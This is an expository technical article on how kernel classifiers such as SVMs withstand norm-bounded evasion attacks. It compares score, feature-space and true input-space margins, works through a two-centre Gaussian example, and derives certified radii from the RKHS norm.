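# Robustness of kernel classifiers to norm-bounded input perturbations: gradient-based attacks and true margins

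## Kernel classifiers and norm-bounded perturbations

A kernel classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a new input to a class by comparing it with stored training examples. It computes the input's similarity to each example, multiplies each similarity by a weight fixed during training, and adds the results to get a score. With two classes, the sign of the score determines the class. The best-known kernel classifier is the support vector machine (SVM), which Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik introduced in 1992 and which competed with neural networks on handwriting recognition in the 1990s. Interest in kernel machines has since revived, partly because they approximate neural networks in certain regimes, as Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*.

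An adversary can make a kernel classifier err by slightly changing its input. If each pixel in a correctly classified photograph of a coat is shifted by a few per cent of its range, a person still sees the same coat, but the classifier's score may change sign. Finding the smallest shift that changes the sign requires exact definitions of the score and of the shift's size.

### Kernels and their function spaces

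A kernel $k(x,x')$ takes two inputs and returns a number. For $k$ to count as a kernel there must be some map $\Phi$ from inputs into a space with a dot product such that

$$k(x,x') = \langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x')\rangle .$$

The feature map $\Phi$ maps inputs into the feature space. *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) gives an example in which $\Phi$ can be written explicitly. The kernel $\langle x,x'\rangle^2$ corresponds to the map that lists all ordered products of two coordinates of $x$. For an image of 784 pixels, that list has 614,656 entries, but computing the kernel takes only one dot product of length 784 and one squaring. A method that needs only dot products in feature space can therefore run without computing $\Phi(x)$. For some kernels it has to, because the feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

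We can also test whether a symmetric function $k$ is a kernel without using $\Phi$. It is a kernel exactly when it is positive definite, meaning that $\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(x_i,x_j) \ge 0$ for every finite set of inputs and every choice of real numbers $a_i$. Every kernel satisfies this inequality because the double sum is the squared length of $\sum_i a_i\Phi(x_i)$. Proving the converse requires building a feature space from $k$ alone, and later bounds rely on this construction.

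Send each input $x$ to the function $k(\cdot,x)$, which gives the similarity of any point to $x$. Form all finite weighted sums $f=\sum_i a_i k(\cdot,x_i)$, and let the dot product of $f$ with another such sum $g=\sum_j b_j k(\cdot,z_j)$ be $\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j k(x_i,z_j)$. Taking $g = k(\cdot,x)$ gives

$$\langle f, k(\cdot,x)\rangle = f(x),$$

the reproducing property: evaluating $f$ at a point amounts to taking a dot product. Adding the limits of convergent sequences completes the space, which then bears the name reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Each kernel has exactly one.

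The length of $f$ in this space is its RKHS norm. For a finite sum it equals $\sqrt{a^\top K a}$, where $K$ is the Gram matrix, the table of kernel values between the points $x_i$. A function needs a larger norm to take very different values at similar inputs. If $k(x,x)=1$ for every input, the least-norm function that takes the value $+1$ at one point and $-1$ at another has norm $\sqrt{2/(1-k)}$, where $k$ is the similarity of the two points. This norm is about 1.4 for dissimilar points with $k=0$ and about 14 for near-duplicates with $k=0.99$.

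### From the training problem to a weighted sum

Training looks for a function that fits the labels without a large norm. With labels $y_i$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) + \lambda \|f\|^2$$

over the whole RKHS, where the loss $\ell$ charges for a bad fit and $\lambda>0$ sets the price of a large norm. A search through an infinite-dimensional space sounds hopeless. By the representer theorem, though, every minimiser has the form $\sum_{i=1}^n c_i k(\cdot,x_i)$, so that only $n$ numbers remain to be found.

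We can split any candidate $f$ into a weighted sum of the functions $k(\cdot,x_i)$ and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, the remainder is zero at every training point, so it does not affect the losses. A nonzero remainder increases the norm, however, so removing it lowers the objective. A minimiser therefore has no remainder.

SVMs usually carry an extra constant $b$, and the full score is

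$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n c_i\, k(x,x_i) + b .$$

The penalty does not apply to $b$, so the plain form of the theorem does not quite cover this case. *Geometric Learning with Positively Decomposable Kernels* (2023) notes that minimising jointly over the function and $b$ requires the parametric extension of the theorem, which Schölkopf and co-workers proved in 2001. The RKHS norm of such a classifier means the norm of the sum without $b$. Yadav and colleagues omit the constant. It matters most far from the data, where the score approaches $b$ if the kernel decays to zero, so the classifier assigns all distant points to the same class.

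Most kernel classifiers use one of three losses. The SVM uses the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-y f(x))$, which is zero when the score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Kernel ridge regression uses the square loss $(y-f(x))^2$, which treats the labels as numerical targets and so also penalizes a score of $+3$ when the label is $+1$. Kernel logistic regression uses $\log(1+e^{-y f(x)})$, which approaches zero as $y f(x)$ grows but never reaches it.

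These differences show up in the weights. Where the loss is differentiable, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$c_i = -\frac{\ell'(f(x_i))}{2\lambda},$$

with $\ell'$ the slope of the loss in the score. (This is for the version without $b$, but the formula for $c_i$ does not change if one adds it.) In ridge regression each weight is the remaining error at that training point divided by $\lambda$, and finding all of them means solving one linear system, $(K+\lambda I)c=y$. The logistic loss has a slope everywhere, so every training point keeps some weight, and an iterative method has to find it. The hinge loss is flat beyond 1. Training points that the SVM classifies with room to spare get weight zero and drop out of the sum, and the ones that remain are the support vectors.

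With more than two classes, the model usually computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Yadav and colleagues instead train a separate two-class SVM for every pair of classes, or 45 SVMs for ten classes.

### The usual kernels

Write $r=\|x-x'\|_2$ for the ordinary distance between two inputs. Four kernels recur in work on robustness:

- linear: $\langle x,x'\rangle$
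- polynomial: $(\langle x,x'\rangle + a)^p$, with $a\ge 0$ and $p$ a positive whole number
- Gaussian: $\exp(-\gamma r^2)$, with $\gamma = 1/(2\sigma^2)$
- Laplacian: $\exp(-r/\sigma)$

With the linear kernel, the sum reduces to $\langle w,x\rangle+b$, where $w=\sum_i c_i x_i$, and the decision boundary is a hyperplane in the input space. With the other kernels, the boundary is still a hyperplane in feature space, but it can curve in the input space, and for the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels it may enclose individual training points. The length scale $\sigma$ sets how far a training point's influence reaches. A large precision $\gamma$ means a small $\sigma$ and a narrow kernel.

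The meaning of $\gamma$ differs between papers, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, write the Gaussian kernel as $\exp(-r^2/\gamma^2)$, so a larger $\gamma$ gives a wider kernel. Yadav and colleagues use $\gamma$ for the power of the distance in the exponent, which is 1 for the Laplacian kernel and 2 for the Gaussian.

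Both kernels belong to one family, the Matérn kernels, with a smoothness parameter $\nu>0$:

$$k_\nu(x,x') = \frac{2^{1-\nu}}{\Gamma(\nu)}\left(\frac{\sqrt{2\nu}\,r}{\sigma}\right)^{\nu} B_\nu\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2\nu}\,r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $B_\nu$ the modified Bessel function of the second kind. At $r=0$ the formula takes its limiting value, 1. Nobody needs the Bessel function in practice, because at half-integer $\nu$ the expression reduces to a polynomial times an exponential. At $\nu=1/2$ it is the Laplacian kernel, at $\nu=3/2$ it is $(1+\sqrt3\,r/\sigma)\exp(-\sqrt3\,r/\sigma)$, and as $\nu$ grows without limit it tends to the Gaussian.

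The parameter $\nu$ controls how smooth the score is, which matters to an attacker who follows the score's derivatives. At a tenth of the length scale from a training point, the similarity has fallen from 1 to about 0.905 for the Laplacian kernel, 0.987 for $\nu=3/2$, and 0.995 for the Gaussian. The Laplacian kernel has a sharp peak at $r=0$ and no derivative there, so the score has a kink at every training point with a non-zero weight. The Gaussian has a rounded top and derivatives of every order. For the cases between, *Feature maps for the Laplacian kernel and its generalizations* (2025) states that a random function (a Gaussian process) with a Matérn kernel as its covariance has $\lceil\nu\rceil-1$ derivatives in the mean-square sense, hence none at $\nu=1/2$ and one at $\nu=3/2$. Data give little guidance on choosing $\nu$. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) observes that differentiability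 is hard to estimate from a finite sample, and that using the Gaussian in effect removes the question by fixing $\nu$ at infinity.

### What the attacker may change

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The relevant attacks here are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters only the input at test time and leaves the trained weights and stored examples unchanged. Much of the older literature on "robust" kernel methods instead concerns outliers and wrong labels in the training data, which researchers have tried to handle with losses such as the Huber and Cauchy losses. A model that is robust to these training errors can still be vulnerable to evasion attacks.

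Write the altered input as $x+\delta$. The attacker has a budget $\varepsilon$ and must keep $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$ for an agreed norm:

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_j|\delta_j|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\Big(\sum_j\delta_j^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j| .$$

Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the attacker can change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. An $L_1$ budget limits the total change across pixels, so the attacker can change one pixel a lot or many pixels slightly. An $L_2$ budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length. The altered input must also stay valid, so if brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a black pixel can only get lighter.

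Budgets in different norms are not comparable as bare numbers. In $d$ dimensions

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty ,$$

and a change of equal size in every coordinate reaches the upper limit. A common $L_\infty$ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. An image of $28\times28$ pixels has $d=784$ and $\sqrt d=28$, so this budget allows an $L_2$ change of up to $28\times 8/255$, about 0.88. On a colour image of $32\times32$ pixels, with 3,072 coordinates, the same 8/255 allows about 1.74. Going the other way, an attacker with an $L_2$ budget of 0.88 could put all of it into one pixel and turn it from black to nearly white, which the $L_\infty$ budget forbids. A statement that a model withstands changes of size 0.5 has no content until the norm and the scale of the inputs come with it.

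The effect of a perturbation budget depends on the dual of the norm that measures it. The dual norm of a vector $g$ is the largest value of $\langle g,\delta\rangle$ over all $\delta$ of norm at most 1. The dual of $L_p$ is $L_q$ with $1/p+1/q=1$, so $L_2$ is its own dual, while $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ are dual to each other. For a linear classifier with weight vector $w$, the largest score shift under an $L_p$ budget of $\varepsilon$ is exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, provided the limits on legal inputs allow the required perturbation. An $L_\infty$ attacker achieves this shift by moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight. If all 784 weights equal 0.01, an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 can shift the score by about 0.25, while an $L_2$ budget of the same size can shift it by less than 0.01.

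For a curved score the same calculation, with the gradient in place of $w$, is only an approximation close to $x$.

Norm balls suit images better than tabular data. In a bank's customer records, some columns are categories, others are whole numbers, and certain combinations cannot occur, so a point inside the ball may not describe a possible customer. Yadav and colleagues use an attack that checks candidate inputs against such constraints.

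### Robust accuracy and the attacker's access

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test points that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share that it gets right under every allowed change:

$$\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon = 1-\Pr\big\{\text{some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon \text{ makes the decision at } x+\delta \text{ differ from } y\big\}.$$

Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at $\varepsilon=0$, since a point the model already misclassifies counts as an error without any attack. It cannot rise as $\varepsilon$ grows.

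It is hard to check whether some $\delta$ succeeds, because nobody can try every point in a 784-dimensional ball. An attacker instead searches, typically for the $\delta$ within the budget that maximizes the loss. A kernel classifier's score is linear in the weights, so with any of the losses above, training is a convex problem that a standard solver can finish. But the score is not linear in the input, except with the linear kernel, and the attacker's problem has no such guarantee. The search can stall at a point from which no small step helps, even though a successful $\delta$ exists elsewhere in the ball.

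How an attacker searches for a perturbation depends on what they can see, so NIST treats white-box and black-box evasion attacks separately. A white-box attacker of a kernel classifier knows the kernel, the weights and the stored training examples, and can use them to compute the exact gradient of the score wherever one exists. The standard white-box method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated steps along the gradient and moves the result back into the norm ball after each one. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and has to estimate a useful direction from them. Yadav and colleagues run both kinds of attack because the black-box attack should be weaker, given its limited access, and if it is stronger, something is wrong with the gradients.

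Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. If an evaluation reports 70 per cent, the attack has found misclassified inputs within the budget for 30 per cent of the test points, but such inputs may also exist for some of the other 70 per cent. For a single input, a successful $\delta$ shows that the decision boundary is at most $\|\delta\|$ away, though it may be much nearer. If the search fails, either the boundary lies outside the ball or the search missed it. How close is the distance an attack finds to the true distance, and what could rule out a nearer boundary without trying every point?

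## Three meanings of margin

"Margin" can refer to three quantities, one of which is the distance an attacker must move an input to cross the decision boundary. The other two are convenient substitutes because they follow directly from the trained classifier's score. Reporting them instead does little harm with a linear kernel, but with a Gaussian kernel both can increase while the decision boundary stays the same.

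### Definitions

Take an input $x$ that the classifier assigns to its correct class $y$. The score margin is how far the score is from changing the decision. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$ it is $y f(x)$, and with one score per class it is

$$f_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y} f_j(x).$$

The score margin has the units of $f$. Multiplying all the weights and the constant $b$ by 10 makes it ten times larger without changing any decision. Neural network researchers call the same quantity the logit margin or, as in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the class margin.

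The feature-space margin is the score margin divided by the RKHS norm, $y f(x)/\|f\|$, which is the distance in feature space from $\Phi(x)$ to the separating hyperplane. Rescaling $f$ does not change this margin, because the numerator and denominator grow together. Replacing the kernel $k$ with $4k$, however, doubles every distance in feature space, and so doubles the margin even though the classifier is the same. With several classes there is a hyperplane for each pair, and the margin is the smallest value of $(f_y(x)-f_j(x))/\|f_y-f_j\|$ over the other classes $j$. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) give the equivalent formula for the last layer of a neural network and point out that the score margin is proportional to it only if the norms in the denominators are all equal.

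The true margin is the smallest change to the input that flips the decision. Writing $\hat y$ for the classifier's decision,

$$m_p(x)=\inf\{\|\delta\|_p : \hat y(x+\delta)\neq y\}.$$

This definition depends only on the classifier's decisions, so the scale of $f$ or the kernel does not affect the true margin. However, the margin does depend on the choice of norm and the units of the input. If only some inputs are legal, the infimum is taken over those, which can make the margin larger but never smaller. Other names for the true margin include input margin, minimum distortion and robust radius.

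### The linear case

Let $f(x)=\langle w,x\rangle+b$ and suppose $f(x)>0$. To flip the decision, the attacker has to lower the score by $f(x)$. Since a budget of $\varepsilon$ can shift a linear score by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, the smallest budget that reaches the boundary is

$$m_p(x)=\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

For instance, let $w=(3,4)$ and the score be 14. The $L_2$ margin is $14/5=2.8$. Under $L_\infty$ the dual norm is $3+4=7$, so the margin is $14/7=2$. Lowering both coordinates by 2 removes $6+8=14$ from the score. Under $L_1$ the dual norm is the largest entry, 4, so the margin is $14/4=3.5$, and the smallest change that reaches the boundary lowers only the second coordinate, by 3.5.

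An evaluator can compute the robust accuracy of a linear classifier exactly, without running an attack. *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Dohmatob, 2024) scales the weight vector $w$ so that its dual norm is 1. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can then cause errors on the points with $y f(x)\le\varepsilon$ and no others, up to ties on the boundary, so one score per test point gives robust accuracy at every budget. For $L_2$ perturbations, the true margin also equals the feature-space margin, because the feature map is the identity and the RKHS norm is $\|w\|_2$.

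The formula gives the distance to the boundary in the worst direction. A random direction in $d$ dimensions typically has a component along $w$ of only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length, so random noise has to be roughly $\sqrt d$ times as long as the true $L_2$ margin before it flips the decision. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a result of this kind for linear classifiers and extends it to boundaries that curve only slightly. For a 784-pixel image the factor is about 28, so a classifier's decision can stay the same under a good deal of random noise even at points very close to the boundary.

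### Distances in feature space

A kernel SVM is a linear classifier in feature space, and it maximises its margin in that space. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, look for the hyperplane whose distance $M$ from the nearest training example is greatest. The scale of the weight vector $w$ is free, so they fix it by requiring $M\|w\|=1$, which turns maximising $M$ into minimising $\|w\|$. They wanted a large $M$ to improve accuracy on new examples and did not consider evasion attacks.

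If an attacker could edit $\Phi(x)$ directly, the feature-space margin would be exactly the distance they had to move it, as in the linear case. Dohmatob mentions this setting. An ordinary attacker edits $x$, and so can reach only those points of feature space that are images of inputs. These points form a surface, which *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) describes as parameterised by the input coordinates, with a metric that can be derived from the kernel. For 784-pixel images and a Gaussian kernel, this surface is 784-dimensional and the feature space has infinitely many dimensions, so most points in the space are not the image of any input.

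The feature-space margin is the distance from $\Phi(x)$ to the nearest point of the hyperplane, and usually no input maps to that point. When $k(x,x)=1$, as for the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels, every image $\Phi(x)$ has length 1. If there is no constant $b$ and the feature-space margin is $m$, then by Pythagoras the nearest point has length $\sqrt{1-m^2}$. This is less than 1 whenever $m>0$, so no input maps to that point.

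Distances along the surface are also distorted. For these kernels

$$\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|^2 = 2-2k(x,x').$$

With the Gaussian kernel, the right-hand side is close to $r^2/\sigma^2$ when the input distance $r$ is small. The feature map therefore scales all small distances by about the same factor, which agrees with the metric $\sigma^{-2}\delta_{ij}$ that *Parsimonious Mahalanobis Kernel for the Classification of High Dimensional Data* (2012) gives for this kernel. Beyond a few length scales, the feature-space distance levels off at $\sqrt2$, so inputs 5 length scales apart are about as distant in feature space as inputs 500 apart. The feature-space margin (again without $b$) cannot exceed 1, however far away the boundary is in input space.

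Some training methods deliberately change the distances between inputs in feature space. Amari and Wu's procedure trains an SVM, uses its support vectors to locate the boundary, multiplies the kernel by a factor that varies with position, and trains a second SVM with the new kernel. *Conformal Transformation of Kernels* (2024) applies this procedure to text classification.

For continuous kernels on a bounded set of inputs, a small change to the input produces a small change in feature space. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) concludes that robustness in feature space is the stronger requirement and implies robustness in the input space. This is why a feature-space margin can yield a certified radius. The converse does not hold, because the boundary can be far from the input even when the feature-space margin is small.

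### The first-order estimate

Near $x$, a curved score behaves like the linear one $f(x)+\langle\nabla f(x),\delta\rangle$. Pretending that this holds all the way to the boundary gives the first-order estimate

$$\hat m_p(x)=\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_q}.$$

How far it can overshoot depends on how much the gradient changes along the way. Let $t$ be the true margin and suppose that the gradient, measured in the dual norm, changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. On the way to the nearest boundary point the score falls by $|f(x)|$. The linear term accounts for at most $\|\nabla f(x)\|_q\,t$ of that and the bending for at most $\beta t^2/2$. Dividing by the gradient norm,

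$$\hat m_p(x)\le t+\frac{\beta t^2}{2\|\nabla f(x)\|_q}.$$

The estimate is therefore good for points close to the boundary where the score is steep. It gets worse with distance and can be far too large where the score is nearly flat. It can also be too small if the score is steep at $x$ but flattens out before reaching zero. Yadav and colleagues use the same linearisation in a training method that requires a twice differentiable kernel. The Laplacian kernel is not twice differentiable at the training points.

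### Two centres and one fixed boundary

All of this is easier to see where the true margin is known. Put one training point at $a=(-1,0)$ with weight $+1$ and another at $b=(1,0)$ with weight $-1$, and use the Gaussian kernel with no constant term:

$$f(x)=\exp(-\gamma\|x-a\|_2^2)-\exp(-\gamma\|x-b\|_2^2).$$

The score is positive exactly when $x$ is closer to $a$ than to $b$. The decision boundary is therefore the vertical axis, for every $\gamma$, and the point $(-1.1,0)$ always has a true $L_2$ margin of 1.1. (The $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ margins are 1.1 too, because the shortest route is horizontal.)

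At this point the squared distances to the centres are 0.01 and 4.41. With $\gamma=0.1$ the score is $e^{-0.001}-e^{-0.441}\approx0.356$. The squared RKHS norm is $2-2k(a,b)=2-2e^{-4\gamma}$, which gives a norm of 0.812. Repeating the calculation with $\gamma=1$:

| At the point (−1.1, 0) | $\gamma=0.1$ | $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score margin | 0.356 | 0.978 |
| RKHS norm | 0.812 | 1.401 |
| Feature-space margin | 0.438 | 0.698 |
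| First-order estimate | 1.42 | 6.65 |
| True $L_2$ margin | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The two classifiers make identical decisions everywhere in the plane, but anyone who chose $\gamma$ by the score margin, the feature-space margin or the first-order estimate would pick $\gamma=1$ as the more robust setting.

The score margin rises because the narrower kernel removes nearly all of the distant centre's influence, which falls from 0.643 at $\gamma=0.1$ to 0.012 at $\gamma=1$. Dividing by the norm corrects for only part of this. At $\gamma=1$ the nearest point of the hyperplane has length 0.716, well inside the unit sphere on which all the images lie. The nearest image of a boundary point, $\Phi(0,0)$, is 1.185 from $\Phi(-1.1,0)$, while the hyperplane is 0.698 away. With the wider kernel the two distances are close (0.477 and 0.438) because the surface of images between the input and the boundary is nearly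 flat.

The first-order estimate is inaccurate for a different reason. At $\gamma=1$ the score peaks at about $(-1.033,0)$, where the gradient is zero and the estimate is infinite. Just to the left of the peak, at $(-1.1,0)$, the gradient is small and has the wrong sign, so an attacker who follows it to lower the score initially moves away from the boundary. The estimate is more accurate closer to the axis, where it is 0.615 at $(-0.5,0)$ and 0.101 at $(-0.1,0)$, against true margins of 0.5 and 0.1. Further out it is too small. At $(-2,0)$ it is 0.50, a quarter of the true margin. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true margin.

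Errors like these occur because the score bends between the input and the boundary. The boundary here is a straight line, so it has no curvature. *Robustness of classifiers* measures the curvature of a boundary by the largest ball that fits on one side of it and touches it at a given point, and its results for nonlinear classifiers require that curvature to be small. Pictures of a nearly flat boundary cannot rule out bending in the score between the input and the boundary.

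### Ranking points within one classifier

Score margins may not be comparable across classifiers, but they could still rank a single classifier's inputs correctly. Ngnawé and colleagues call a classifier margin-consistent if inputs with larger score margins always have larger true margins. They prove that a classifier is margin-consistent if and only if, for every perturbation budget, some threshold on the score margin separates the vulnerable inputs from the robust ones.

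They then tested 32 adversarially trained neural networks (networks whose training examples include attacked inputs) on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, two collections of small colour photographs. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.85, and only two networks were below 0.68. The input distances came from an attack that looks for the nearest boundary point, so these are strictly correlations with attack distances. However, the share of points whose distance exceeded 8/255 matched the robust accuracy under a separate, stronger set of attacks to within 1.3 percentage points on average for CIFAR10 and 0.5 for CIFAR100.

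Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the networks are margin-consistent because their feature maps preserve distances locally, up to a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. The Gaussian kernel's feature map does this everywhere, by the calculation above, but the two-centre classifier is still not margin-consistent. With $\gamma=1$ its score is 0.368 at both $(-2,0)$ and about $(-0.256,0)$, although the true margin is nearly eight times larger at the first point. Preserving distances locally helps only if the boundary is within about a length scale of the input. This may well be true of adversarially trained networks on photographs, since their vulnerable points are all close to the boundary, but it need not be true of a kernel machine with a small $\sigma$.

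### Maximising the margin in the input space

Akaho's *Maximing the Margin in the Input Space* (2018) tries to maximise the SVM's margin in the input space, where perturbations are measured, rather than in the feature space. The work dates from 2002, but the posted text is dated 2018. Akaho observes that an ordinary SVM sometimes leaves a very small margin in the input space because the two spaces measure distance so differently. The input-space margin is hard to maximise because the distance to a curved boundary has no explicit formula, and there may be more than one nearest point.

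Akaho's algorithm starts from the ordinary SVM and alternates between two steps. The first estimates the nearest boundary point for each training example by repeating the first-order calculation with the gradient taken at the latest estimate instead of at $x$. The second holds these points fixed and solves a quadratic programme for new weights. The linear approximation becomes exact if the estimate reaches the nearest boundary point and the gradient there is nonzero.

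In the two-centre example, the repetition works for the wide kernel, where the estimated distance from $(-1.1,0)$ goes from 1.42 to 1.09 to 1.10. With $\gamma=1$, the first step lands at $(-7.75,0)$, and later steps move further left. Akaho proves convergence only to a local optimum and only under certain conditions, and takes the best of five rounds as a precaution.

In the simulations, Akaho drew 20 training points in the plane from mixtures of Gaussians and used a Gaussian kernel with length scale 1. In one run the input-space margin rose from 0.040 to 0.096. Over 100 runs the new margin was between 1.00 and 27.9 times the old one, and four runs showed no improvement. The test error changed by a factor of between 0.40 and 1.37, so a larger input-space margin did not always mean better accuracy. The margins are estimates from the repeated linearisation, and two-dimensional toy data are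 very different from images. Still, the factor of up to 27.9 indicates that an SVM that optimises distance in feature space can have a true margin much smaller than the largest achievable.

### Minimum and average margin

Both Akaho and the ordinary SVM maximise a minimum, the margin of the training point that is nearest to the boundary. Robust accuracy depends on all the points. An input survives every attack within a budget $\varepsilon$ if its true margin is larger than $\varepsilon$, so $\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon$ is the share of points with margins above $\varepsilon$ (leaving ties aside). On a set without errors, the minimum margin tells us at which budget robust accuracy first drops below 100 per cent. The average margin, with misclassified points counted as zero, is the area under the whole curve:

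$$\text{average margin}=\int_0^\infty \mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon\,d\varepsilon .$$

Maximising the minimum margin can reduce the average margin, even for a linear classifier. Suppose the positive class has nine points at $(10,0)$ and one at $(0,1)$, and the negative class is its reflection through the origin. The hard-margin SVM, which maximises the minimum margin and tolerates no errors, brings its boundary close to the nine points in order to move it away from the tenth, leaving every point at a distance of 0.995. A boundary at 45 degrees lowers the minimum to 0.707 but raises the average to 6.43.

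Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, argue that ordinary training does the same on real data. They rely on a theorem by Soudry and co-workers that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the hard-margin SVM when the data are linearly separable. To test its consequences, they trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST. Because the classifier is linear, they could compute every margin exactly. During training, the minimum margin rose towards the SVM's value. The average margin dropped sharply after the first few passes through the data and kept falling after the training error reached zero. It also fell on the test set, where the error did not rise, so overfitting does not explain the drop.

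The pattern was similar for nonlinear networks on MNIST and CIFAR10, but the evidence is weaker because the distances are approximate. Wu and Yu divide the score margin by the largest gradient norm among random samples near the input, and these samples can miss the point where the norm is largest. Their average also counts a misclassified point's distance as positive, which matters for a CIFAR10 network with 54 per cent accuracy.

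They next added a term to the training objective that rewards a large average margin in feature space, along with a penalty that limits how much the network stretches distances. The average margin of that CIFAR10 network rose from 0.17 to 0.54. Its accuracy under a PGD attack with an $L_2$ budget of 0.4 rose from 10 to 36 per cent, while its ordinary accuracy fell by about four points.

Two of their MNIST figures are hard to reconcile. A convolutional network with ordinary training had an average margin of 1.01 but classified 87.5 per cent of the test points correctly under PGD with a budget of 2.0. If the average distance is 1.01, at most about half of the points can be 2.0 or more from the boundary. Either the distance estimates are too small or the attack missed many perturbations that would have succeeded. With only the penalty on stretching, the same architecture had a larger average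 margin, 1.34, but only 27 per cent accuracy under the same attack.

Wu and Yu do not claim that the two margins always conflict, and on some symmetrical data sets they do not. They also did not train any kernel machines. For a kernel SVM, the argument would apply to margins in feature space, and in full only when $\lambda$ is small. A larger $\lambda$ allows more margin violations. In the example with nine points and one, minimising the hinge loss summed over all 20 points with $\lambda=10$ gives exactly the 45-degree boundary.

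## Lower bounds on the true margin from the kernel

A certified radius is a distance within which the classifier's decision provably cannot change. It never exceeds the true margin and, unlike a failed attack, it covers every perturbation within that distance. For a kernel classifier, the proof can use the kernel, which limits how far an input's image moves in feature space when the input moves a given distance.

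### The certificate from the RKHS norm

Let $x$ be a correctly classified input and $z$ any other input. By the reproducing property, $f(x)-f(z)$ is the dot product of $f$ with $\Phi(x)-\Phi(z)$. (A constant $b$ cancels in the difference.) The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so

$$|f(x)-f(z)|\le \|f\|\,\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(z)\| .$$

*A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (Bietti, Mialon and colleagues, 2019) starts from the same inequality. If the decisions at $x$ and $z$ differ, their scores differ by at least $|f(x)|$. Dividing by $\|f\|$ shows that the feature-space images of $x$ and $z$ are at least $m = |f(x)|/\|f\|$ apart, where $m$ is the feature-space margin at $x$.

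It remains to turn a distance in feature space into a distance between inputs. For the Gaussian kernel the squared feature-space distance is $2-2\exp(-\gamma r^2)$. Requiring this to be at least $m^2$ and solving for $r$ gives

$$r\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{-\ln(1-m^2/2)}{\gamma}} .$$

The right-hand side is the certified $L_2$ radius. Because $2-2\exp(-\gamma r^2)$ is at most $2\gamma r^2$, a simpler but slightly smaller certified radius is $m/\sqrt{2\gamma}=\sigma m$, the length scale times the feature-space margin.

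With several classes, the same formula holds with $m$ as the smallest margin over the competing classes. A large constant $b$ can make $m$ at least $\sqrt2$, where the logarithm is undefined. Every input then gets the same decision, because the images of any two inputs are less than $\sqrt2$ apart.

The two-centre classifier has a true margin of 1.1 at the point $(-1.1,0)$, both with $\gamma=0.1$ and with $\gamma=1$. With $\gamma=0.1$, the feature-space margin $m$ is 0.438, so $m^2/2$ is 0.096 and $-\ln(1-m^2/2)$ is 0.101. Dividing by $\gamma$ and taking the square root gives a certified radius of 1.00. With the narrower kernel, $\gamma=1$, the feature-space margin is larger, at 0.698, but the certified radius is smaller, at 0.53.

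At $\gamma=1$, all of the loss comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step, because the conversion between distances is exact for the Gaussian kernel. The image of the nearest boundary point is 1.185 away, and substituting 1.185 for $m$ in the formula gives the true margin, 1.1. The Cauchy–Schwarz step instead uses the straight-line distance to the hyperplane, 0.698, along a path through points that are not the image of any input.

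### Why narrow kernels weaken the certificate

The feature-space margin of a Gaussian-kernel classifier without a constant term is at most 1, so the certified radius is at most $\sqrt{\ln 2/\gamma}$, or about 1.18 length scales, however far away the boundary is. In the two-centre example, this upper bound is 2.63 for $\gamma=0.1$ and 0.83 for $\gamma=1$.

At most points, the certified radius is well below the ceiling. At $(-2,0)$, where the true margin is 2, it is 1.44 with the wide kernel and 0.19 with the narrow one. Farther left, the score decays towards zero and the certified radius shrinks with it, while the true margin keeps growing.

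The lower bound becomes looser with more training points. Suppose the kernel is so narrow that $n$ training points are nearly orthogonal in feature space. A classifier that scores $+1$ or $-1$ on each of them has weights close to $\pm1$ and an RKHS norm of about $\sqrt n$. The feature-space margin at a training point is then about $1/\sqrt n$, and the certified radius is about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, or $\sigma/100$ for 10,000 points. The classifier's decisions approach those of the nearest-neighbour rule, which assigns each input to the class of the closest training point. Under that rule, the true margin at a training point is at least half the distance to the nearest point of another class and does not depend on $\sigma$.

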